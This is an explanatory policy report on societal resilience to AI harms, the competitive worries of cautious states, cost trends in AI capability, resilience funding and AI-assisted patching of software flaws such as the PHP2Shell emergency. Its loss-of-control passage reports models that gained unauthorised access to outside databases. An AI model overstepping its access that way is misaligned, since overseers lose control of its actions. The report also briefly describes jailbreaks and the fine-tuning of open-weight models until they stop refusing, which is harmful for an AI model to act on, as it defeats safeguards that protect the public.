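# Societal Resilience to AI Harms and the Competitive Position of Cautious Countries

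## Why do governments worry about both AI harms and being overtaken?

Societal resilience to AI harms is a society's capacity to adapt to damage that artificial intelligence makes possible, to keep essential functions such as hospitals, electricity and payments going while the damage lasts, and to recover afterwards. It concerns governments because regulating companies on their own territory does not stop people abroad from building and misusing AI, and the harm can easily cross borders. Governments also worry that a cautious state, meaning one that accepts or would accept slower or costlier AI development for the sake of safety, may fall behind a less careful rival in industry or in arms.

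### The systems in question

Most of the concern centres on general-purpose AI, which is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from summarising a contract to writing a computer program. The most capable of these models at any time are called frontier models. Building one takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, and makes no policy recommendations. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so few can afford to build one. American developers produced 64.5% of the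 notable models of 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2%, so nearly every other government has to deal with AI built elsewhere.

AI developers differ in whether they release their models' weights, the numbers set in training that largely determine a model's behaviour. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own machines, which lets them keep sensitive data there. Researchers, small firms and speakers of languages that large companies neglect benefit a good deal from open-weight models.

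An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. It might create files, act on websites or hand part of the work to other agents. Diffusion is the spread of an AI capability to more users, firms and countries, and it happens largely regardless of nationality. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, gives the example of Airbnb, an American company whose customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

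### Four kinds of harm

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to hurt someone. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations, according to Bengio and colleagues. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can also use this ability, and nobody yet knows which side will gain more from it.

Accidents happen when an AI system fails to do what its users wanted, even though no one intended harm. One study of more than 300,000 real interactions in medical use found that models with strong test scores before release still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses afterwards.

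Loss of control is harder to assess. The term covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas. By November *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, described several hypothetical risks as having become serious, documented concerns: models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face raises similar concerns. Unauthorised access is a warning sign, but it does not show that a system has become impossible to stop.

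AI can disrupt the economy and society even when it works as intended and its users mean well. The early evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed showed no effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Better filters on a model may stop fraudsters, but they will not help junior copywriters whose employers no longer need them.

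### Two problems and how they connect

Even if a country writes good rules and every developer on its territory obeys them, it is still exposed to foreign models. With closed models, it depends on the providers, which can at least close abusive accounts and fix faults for all users at once. Open-weight models are harder to control. A motivated attacker can download the weights, train the model a little further on harmful examples until it stops refusing requests, and run it where nobody is monitoring. A hosting site can take the file down, which deters casual users, but it cannot recall copies people have already made. Chan also raised the possibility that a sophisticated attacker could split a task among several American and Chinese providers so that no one company sees enough of it to intervene.

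Domestic rules still matter, especially where the leading developers are. A careful American law would directly cover much of frontier AI development. The same law in a country with no frontier developer would mostly cover imported AI systems, and firms could respond by moving or withholding a product.

Countries that restrain AI development may fall behind those that don't. Bengio and colleagues write that countries may have to weigh progress in their own AI capabilities against safety measures that could slow it, "particularly if they perceive other countries as not adopting comparable measures". A government that wrongly believes its rivals are careless therefore faces the same pressure as one that is right. The statement does not quantify how much any given safety measure slows development, and some may slow it very little.

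President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's client note. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a law firm's summary, links the withdrawal to worries that the order could hinder American competitiveness. On 2 June the president signed a scaled-back version that imposes no new mandatory rules on developers. It still tells federal agencies to harden their own systems against AI-enabled attacks, so the competitive worry seems to have affected the rules for companies but not the resilience measures.

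In April 2026 Chan put China's best models several months or more behind the best American ones, a lead small enough to make even a short delay look risky. But a country can be overtaken in several ways. Chan described Chinese policymakers as less interested in artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches people at nearly all mental work, than in using AI in factories, hospitals and government. A country could keep the best model and still lose ground in robotics, or in the number of foreign firms that build on its technology. Delaying a training run most directly affects the quality of the model.

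Resilience bears on both problems, but it does more to limit AI harms than to keep a country from being overtaken. If a foreign open-weight model turns out to be good at breaking into networks, a hospital with offline backups may lose a few days' work to an attacker who uses it, while a hospital without them may lose its records or pay a ransom. Neither hospital had any say in the model's release, but preparation reduces the harm that other people's carelessness can do. Without it, a cautious state can lose out through slower development and still suffer damage from models it declined to build. Backups do not help a country that is falling behind in weapons or exports, so resilience alone cannot settle the argument about restraint.

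Fear of losing a race can in turn draw money and officials' attention towards capability. Spending on capability far exceeds spending on resilience. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The resilience efforts that Bengio and colleagues list include a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, and seed grants worth up to £4 million in total from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged far more, $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes the money is for.

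It is unclear how much of that gap comes from fear of rivals, since companies would spend heavily on profitable products even without foreign competitors. Bengio and colleagues say resilience gets little funding because its benefits spread so widely that no single investor collects enough of them. If they are right, easing the rivalry would free some money and attention, but governments would still have to pay for much of the preparation.

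Officials must also decide before the evidence is conclusive, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules and slow the country's AI progress for no benefit, but waiting for proof may leave its population exposed to harm.

### What four governments ask of developers

Comparing what each government requires is safer than sorting countries into responsible and less responsible ones, as discussions of this subject often do. People contest those labels, with reason. Investigations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and by others have found Chinese models weaker than American ones at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. That counts against Chinese developers, but the center belongs to one of the competitors, and Chan, who cited its work, also called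 policy on AI risk "largely underdeveloped" and said that governments had left it to the private sector. Companies within one country also vary. People who mainly fear the most capable systems will look first at the American companies building them, while those who mainly fear copies that nobody can recall will look at Chinese open-weight releases, which a poorer country may regard as its only affordable access to good AI.

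In the United States, the binding duties come from individual states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments before they release a frontier model (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). New York's RAISE Act applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must register by 1 January 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The Illinois law starts in 2027. The federal executive order issued in June invites developers to give the government access to certain models for 30 days before deployment, and rules out mandatory licensing (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*). Six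 companies have also promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the voluntary White House Accord (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

The European Union has a single AI law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with it. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

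China combines binding rules for public services with softer guidance on frontier risks. Its 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require public-facing services that can sway opinion to complete a security assessment and a filing. Seventeen Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety pledges, and a 2025 government framework offers non-binding advice on managing risks. Bengio and colleagues list no British law comparable to those in the EU and California. Their survey ends in December 2025, so Chinese or British rules may have changed since.

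| | Testing before release | Incident reporting | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Voluntary 30-day government access | No new duty in the June 2026 order | None in the June 2026 order |
| California | Developer assesses catastrophic risks and publishes a summary | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Developer publishes a safety framework | Within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
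| European Union | Developers of the most advanced models evaluate them and assess risks | Serious incidents go to the EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
| China | Security assessment and filing for public-facing services that can sway opinion | Providers report illegal content to the authorities | Warnings, suspension of service, and penalties under other laws |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary, with the AI Security Institute | No AI-specific duty in the December 2025 survey | No AI-specific penalty in the December 2025 survey |

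The American state laws mainly require disclosure. A developer must explain how it manages risk and report when something goes wrong, but it doesn't need official approval before releasing a model. China's assessment and filing rules come closer to requiring approval, but much of their focus is on what a service tells the public rather than on whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. A ranking of the four by caution would therefore depend on which harm is considered.

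The fines differ more than the duties do. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine is about $300 million, a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. It is still unclear whether fines of either size change what developers do. Bengio and colleagues reviewed the new legal requirements and found it too early to assess in detail any effect on companies' practices or on the risks themselves.

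## How does a society adapt to AI it cannot stop from spreading?

Duties on developers affect what a model can do or who can access it. Some dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, and a society can then limit the damage only by changing other things, such as how banks check payments or how hospitals store records. Adaptation means reducing the harm expected from an AI capability at a given level of spread, without changing the AI itself. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) sets out a framework for it.

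They compare it with climate policy, where cutting emissions reduces warming and flood defences limit the harm from the warming that still happens. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the co-authors, uses road safety as its example. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing and cars did not get slower. Speed limits and drink-driving laws helped. Seatbelts and crumple zones helped too, but they are changes to the car itself, so they correspond to safeguards built into an AI model.

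Bernardi and colleagues argue that safeguards and limits on release will work less well as AI gets cheaper to build. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Supervising ever smaller developers would be impractical, and Bernardi and colleagues think it would also be undesirable. Safeguards also hinder useful work. Removing a model's knowledge of virology makes it less helpful to bioterrorists, but also to students and to scientists studying disease.

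### From a capability to its damage

In the framework, harm results from a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, and that use causes an initial harm, which leads to a wider impact. Adaptation starts at the point of use. Avoidance makes the dangerous use less likely, defence makes that use less likely to cause the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider impact if the harm happens anyway.

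In spear phishing, a criminal writes a message tailored to one person to steal a password or get into a computer system. In one possible case, a company develops a model that writes convincing personal messages, then sells access to it or releases the weights. A criminal uses the model to write to the staff of an arms manufacturer. One engineer types a password into a fake login page, and the criminal copies confidential design files. A foreign government buys the files and reproduces the weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

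The developer could have trained the model to refuse such requests, or closed the criminal's account. Neither would stop someone who runs a downloaded copy with the safeguards removed. The manufacturer can still make its staff harder to target by keeping their names and contact details private, and the police can make the crime riskier by visibly prosecuting it. Both are forms of avoidance. Military strategists would call the hidden contact details deterrence by denial and the prosecutions deterrence by punishment.

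To defend itself, the manufacturer can filter email, train staff to recognise phishing, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets in, false documents planted on the servers may mislead the buyer. Stolen drawings are often hard to use without people who have the right skills, so governments can also make it less attractive for the firm's engineers to work for the foreign power. The remedy for an ordinary financial scam would be simpler, perhaps insurance or compensation.

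A rough calculation shows how the stages combine. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on a group of firms, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × $50,000, or $1 million. If AI makes messages so cheap that attempts rise tenfold, the loss rises to $10 million. Now suppose avoidance halves the attempts to 5,000, defence cuts the success rate to 0.5% and remedy cuts the cost of each success to $20,000. The loss falls to $500,000, half the original figure, even though there are five times as many attempts as there were originally.

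These numbers are invented, and they don't account for criminals changing their methods. Some would switch to phone calls once email filters improved. The result of the multiplication is also much less reassuring when a single successful attack would be a catastrophe.

The framework also covers unintended harm. Bernardi and colleagues describe institutions handing more and more decisions to AI because it looks cheaper or more accurate, until no person can properly oversee the important ones. A regulator could require trials before such decisions are automated, as for new medicines (avoidance). It could also require human sign-off (defence), or have the power to remove a harmful system from its role (remedy). The paper offers these measures as illustrations and makes no claim about how well they would work.

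### The cycle of adaptation

Societies need institutions that can choose among such measures repeatedly. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle with three steps: assess the risks, identify and evaluate possible responses, then put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep running that cycle. But Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, gathered the views of more than 50 experts and found that they could not entirely agree on a meaning. A backup team might use the word to mean restoring a system after an AI agent has deleted something, while a governance team might use it to mean having proof to show a regulator.

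In the phishing case, the first step could begin before the model exists, because reports of large training runs give some indication of where new capabilities will appear. Tests before release can then show how persuasive the model's messages are, and records of use and actual fraud can show what criminals do with it. Next, researchers might compare better filters with staff training, ideally in a controlled trial, and measure both the fraud prevented and the disruption to legitimate email. Firms would then adopt whatever worked best and keep measuring. If staff click on as many bad links after training as before, firms should drop the training and try something else.

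A team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is doing some of this work. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team maps where people use frontier AI, studies who is most vulnerable, and tests possible mitigations. Its first priorities are overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud, and instability in financial markets.

The cycle can stall even when the evidence is good. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. AI moves faster, and its role in a harm is often harder to trace. A bank may know that a customer lost money to a fake message without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

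### How long is the adaptation window?

The adaptation window is the time a society has to prepare between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes cheap and widely available. Its length depends on how fast costs fall, how quickly open-weight models catch up, and whether someone steals or copies the leading model first.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing, which also fell very quickly.

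If a dangerous task followed this trend and cost $1,000,000 at first, it would cost about $77,000 after one year, $5,900 after two and $455 after three. The buyer might have to be a government or a rich criminal group in the first year, but almost anyone could afford it by the end of the third.

The price of a given level of AI performance falls at widely different rates across tasks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Tabarrok (2026) noted in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score less than 18 months later for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower overall decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cited an estimate of only 3.2-fold for problems from the AIME, a mathematics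 contest. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score, with 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. The fastest declines were also the most recent, so Epoch was less sure that they would last.

The time until an attacker can afford a task is ln(starting cost ÷ attacker's budget) ÷ ln(annual fall), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a $1,000,000 task and an attacker with $10,000, the window runs from a little over a year to nearly four:

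| Annual fall in cost | Cost after three years | Time until the task costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (AIME problems, cited in *The Price of Progress*) | about $30,000 | 3.9 years |
| 5-fold (low end in *The Price of Progress*) | $8,000 | 2.9 years |
| 13-fold (Roodman) | $455 | 1.8 years |
| 40-fold (science questions, Epoch AI) | $16 | 1.2 years |

This table is a poor basis for forecasting any particular attack. None of Roodman's five benchmarks involves breaking into a network or deceiving a victim. Developers can also tune a model to do well on a test without improving its general ability, and tests rarely capture the complexities of the real world, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges. Defrauding a company takes many steps in a row, and the target may notice at any of them.

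Many attacks also have costs that AI does not reduce. If $200,000 of the original $1,000,000 pays for laboratory equipment, and only the remaining $800,000 falls 13-fold a year, the attack still costs just over $200,000 after three years. Other attacks can become practical sooner than the trend suggests. A phishing gang that sends thousands of messages needs only a few to work, so an unreliable model that would fail a demanding benchmark may already be good enough. The window has probably closed for ordinary phishing messages.

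Criminals also care about more than price. The cheapest model may belong to a company that monitors its users and closes suspicious accounts, in which case the criminal will wait for an open-weight model that is nearly as good. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the best open models that run on a consumer gaming graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier on several measures of performance. That estimate may be out of date. It also leaves out larger open-weight models, which are probably closer to the frontier and which an attacker could run on rented servers. Many of the strongest come from China, which Chan estimated to be several months or more behind. A year is therefore best treated as a generous estimate of how long the criminal would have to wait.

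The economist Tabarrok argues that open models are less of a threat than they look, because frontier models are getting both smarter and cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This gives ordinary customers a good reason to stay with the frontier companies, and it may help defenders, who can use the better model. But it does little about criminals who want a model that nobody monitors and need it only to reach a fixed level of skill.

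A leak can end the window for adaptation almost at once. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy some of its abilities, can shorten the window without access to the original weights. Running a leaked frontier model still requires enough compute that states and well-funded gangs would probably be able to use it before amateurs could.

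### Is resilience enough without limits on access?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put resilience first. They describe AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, and expect it to change society over decades because organisations are slow to rearrange their work around a new tool. They point out that a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. An email provider can detect the suspicious link and the thousands of similar messages, so it is better placed to stop the fraud. They also worry that restricting access would concentrate AI in a few companies, where one failure could affect everybody. Restrictions would also need the cooperation of nearly every country with capable developers, and a trained model is much easier to copy than enriched uranium.

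Other people accept most of this for phishing but think restrictions are still needed where the window is too short or the attack too hard to defend against. An email provider can update a filter within hours, but a hospital may keep a scanner and its old software for ten years, far longer than any window in the table. Compensation can repay a stolen deposit, but some harms, such as deaths from an engineered pathogen, have no good remedy. Bernardi and colleagues warn of permanent damage "when a pathway to harm proceeds unchecked, even temporarily".

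The argument that slow adoption gives society time to adapt is weaker than it looks, because defenders adopt AI slowly too. A fraudster can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a bank must first complete procurement, testing and staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that AI will take decades to transform the economy, but some attackers could still be years ahead of the institutions they attack.

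Imperfect restrictions can still be useful. If the cost of an attack falls 13-fold each year, a measure that makes the attack ten times as expensive delays the day a given attacker can afford it by about 11 months. Roughly the same reasoning supports staged release, in which a company gradually widens access to a model. Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt. The delay helps only if people use it to prepare. It also holds back defenders, since the ability to find software flaws is as useful for fixing them as for exploiting them, so some proposals give defenders access first.

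How much restriction a threat justifies therefore depends on whether defenders need longer than the window allows, and on how bad the harm would be if they were late. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about phishing, where filters improve quickly and victims can usually recover. It is much harder to rely on resilience alone against an attack that could kill many people before anyone noticed it. Preparation is still worth funding in that case, because the restrictions may fail.

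### Who pays for resilience?

As Bengio and colleagues explained, resilience is short of money because much of it is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a tool for spotting AI-written fraud would cost $10 million to build and would save each of 200 banks $200,000. Together the banks would save $40 million, but no single bank would spend $10 million to save $200,000, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Governments can pay for such tools from taxes, and AISI describes its role as working on mitigations "that may not otherwise happen". The problem is smaller for things like offline backups, because the company that buys them gets most of the benefit.

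Philanthropy can fill some of the gap. The largest pledge that mentions AI resilience is probably the $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation describes the sum as an initial commitment across two programmes, one for life sciences and curing diseases and the other for AI resilience, and does not say how much each will get, though press coverage, including Woollaston's article, has sometimes treated all of it as resilience money. Even the resilience programme covers more than adaptation. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists the programme's first areas as biological threats, cyber threats, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. The last of these mostly means changing the AI itself.

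The foundation has so far spent far less than it pledged. It gave about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Of that, $40.5 million went to 208 American community organisations, as OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports. Giving sped up in 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the New York Times, says that the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over the eight months to early December and paid out several hundred million dollars.

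Only part of the $25 billion is for resilience. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the first resilience grants at more than $130 million, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026), published in June. That is about 0.5% of the $25 billion, though later grants may have raised the resilience total. Medical grants include $100 million announced in April and, according to *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), more than $125 million for scientific datasets.

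OpenAI the company, not the foundation, has promised another $1 billion to help people who defend essential services against cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes this as subsidised access to the company's cyber models, along with training, technical support and partnerships, so a hospital could not spend it on backups or new staff.

The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI. EconoTimes reports that the foundation's stake in the company, made up of shares and rights to shares, was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's value collapsed, the foundation could have less money for resilience, even though the models already in circulation would be no less dangerous. Governments that want a hospital or a power grid to be ready by a particular date would be unwise to rely on the foundation to pay for it.

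## How can governments fix software flaws before attackers use them?

A hospital that wants protection from hackers has to start by keeping its software up to date. Some software mistakes, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider read private files or take over a computer. A correction to a vulnerability is called a patch. AI has made vulnerabilities much easier to find, for both defenders and attackers. For software flaws, the adaptation window lasts until attackers get a model nearly as good as the defenders'.

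### From discovery to installation

Someone who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers, the people who look after its code. The maintainers reproduce the problem, write a patch and check that it breaks nothing else. They may give large users an advance copy under an embargo, a promise to keep the details secret until an agreed date. Then they publish the patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

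Attackers can exploit a flaw before a patch exists if they find it themselves or steal the report describing it. Publishing the patch makes their work easier, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see roughly where the flaw was. A published patch therefore protects organisations that install it quickly but puts the rest in more danger than before.

AI speeds up the parts of fixing a flaw that involve reading and writing code. Maintainers can use it to search for flaws, sort real reports from false ones and draft patches. Attackers can use it to search the same code if it is public, study patches and work out how to turn a flaw into a break-in. AI helps much less with installing patches. A hospital cannot restart the computers on its wards whenever a patch comes out, and it may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to confirm that the patched machine will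 still work. Many organisations have no complete list of the software they run, and some of that software no longer gets patches.

Suppose attackers need 14 days after publication to build an attack and a hospital needs 30 days to install the patch. The hospital is exposed for 16 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days, even if the maintainers used AI to write the patch in an afternoon. The hospital would have to install the patch within 17 days to bring its exposure back to 16 days.

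### Britain's two pilots

The UK government has used frontier models in two pilots to find flaws in its own systems. The pilots helped identify and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026).

The best account of either pilot is the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The centre is a partnership between a government department and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). For a month, teams from nine public bodies met weekly and used the models to scan government code that was already public. Officials had checked this code before publishing it, so the teams could share it with AI companies with little extra review.

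Each team built its own tools. One passed the code through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's conclusions, and then a person checked the results. Another ran conventional scanners first, then had models investigate the findings and assess whether an attacker could combine several small weaknesses into a serious attack.

The teams reported 407 findings. The worst would have let an outsider get past a login, read data or run commands on a government machine. One was in the automated process for updating a key digital service's code, and an outsider could have triggered it by posting a comment. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

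The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding. That excludes staff time, which was probably the larger expense. Some findings were not new dangers, because the teams already knew about the flaws and had other protections in place. The centre did not report how many of the flaws were critical or compare the models with the same staff working for a month without them. It did report that the models followed flaws from one service to another, which ordinary scanners cannot do.

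The Cabinet Office did not break down the total of 1,000 or describe how the other pilot worked. If the total includes all 407 findings, the other pilot must account for roughly 600 more. The Cabinet Office also called the vulnerabilities "potential" in one place but not in another. The total is good evidence that the models produce useful findings, but it is a weak measure of how much safer the government's systems have become.

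The coordination centre concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing". Agents flagged possible flaws much faster than people could check them, and badly aimed searches wasted money and reviewers' time. A second phase will bring in more departments and extend the search to closed code. AISI has already tried something similar on a test copy of its research platform. Staff spent two weeks using models to look for badly configured settings and fixed several real problems.

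### Early access for defenders

A developer can give defenders more time to fix flaws by giving them a new model first. In April 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave about 50 partners a preview version of Claude Mythos so that they could secure important software, under its Project Glasswing programme. IoT Insider reported that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model previously assessed".

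The original partners had a head start of only nine weeks. The storage company Everpure's *Anthropic Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos and Fable 5* dates the launch of Mythos to 7 April and that of Claude Fable 5, the first comparable model open to the public, to 9 June. Fable 5's extra safeguards against misuse may have lengthened that advantage.

Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, noted that Mythos reportedly helped to find 271 flaws of undisclosed severity in the Firefox browser alone, compared with 22 found by an earlier Claude model.

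Fixing the flaws went far more slowly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects by 22 May, and that the projects had definitely patched 97 of them, or about 6%. Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to use, and volunteers maintain many of them. The 6% figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because the maintainers had had at most six weeks and some may have fixed flaws without confirming it. But Anthropic concluded that checking, reporting and patching now limit progress more than discovery does. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* sets out how the company would shift its support towards those steps.

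The programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. That still left out nearly all hospitals, local councils and small software firms, and most of the world's governments. Anthropic offers outsiders a product, Claude Security, that scans code with its public models. RUSI's commentary also warns that Britain could come to depend strategically on such foreign tools. A cautious state without a frontier developer has to rely on a foreign company's choice of partners.

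Being left out may matter less than it seems, because AISI's research and the British pilot both suggested that many models at or near the frontier find flaws about equally well if people build good tools around them. This applies to attackers too, so withholding the best model from them for nine weeks may not stop them from finding much the same flaws.

OpenAI has a comparable programme, Patch the Planet, which arranges security audits for open-source projects. One of those audits led to the largest emergency patching effort of the year.

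### The PHP emergency

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body, funded PHP's first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the audit's findings, a developer noticed signs of a deeper fault in how PHP handles running out of memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that nobody could show how to exploit the fault, and that every possible fix risked breaking other software or creating new problems. The security team, which decided by consensus, stopped and restarted the work for months, a delay the foundation called "a structural failure".

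The doubt ended in August 2026. Calif, a security firm that had begun an AI-assisted audit on 30 July, reported on 11 August that an attacker could use the flaw to run commands on a web server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same flaw that day, and the security firm Wiz did so on 24 August. The maintainers prepared patches for this flaw and a related one, together called PHP2Shell. They gave the patches to large hosting companies in advance and planned to publish them on 22 October.

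The embargo began to fail in its last days. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif had mistakenly published a video of its attack. Copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The foundation brought publication forward by a day. On 20 October the PHP team announced a critical release for the 21st and reserved the right to ship sooner if details leaked, according to Redmond (2026) in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*. Early on the 21st, Chainguard, a security firm with an advance copy, released the fix to its customers before the agreed hour. Any attacker could then study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

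Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, so some attackers did have a head start. This partly supports Lorenc's worry, but the early release protected Chainguard's customers while putting everyone else at greater risk.

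On 21 October, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline rather than risk patching them too late, and banks in Japan also went offline. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that by the next day the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

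That changed within a week. Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that by 28 October China-linked hackers had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government. The mass break-ins that many had feared still did not happen. Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that this was because the embargo had largely held and, by luck, the flaws were hard to exploit.

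In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims cannot settle the question, because the shutdowns may have prevented attacks. The more practical lesson for governments is that some organisations were better able to act than others. Large hosts had the patch before publication, and a bank could go offline for a while, but a small firm with a forgotten web server may never have heard about the problem.

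An analysis that Greig cited found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (about 15%) on versions so old that the project no longer patches them. Some of these may not be vulnerable, but the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Even administrators who had already patched their servers had to do so again on 19 November, when PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

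### Weaknesses in cryptography

PHP's maintainers could fix the problem by changing PHP. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced weaknesses that are harder to fix, because they lie in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Fixing them means replacing the method itself in every program and device that uses it.

Much of this cryptography depends on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two very large prime numbers, but recovering them from the result could take impractically long. Anyone who found a shortcut could read private messages or forge the digital signatures that show a software update is genuine.

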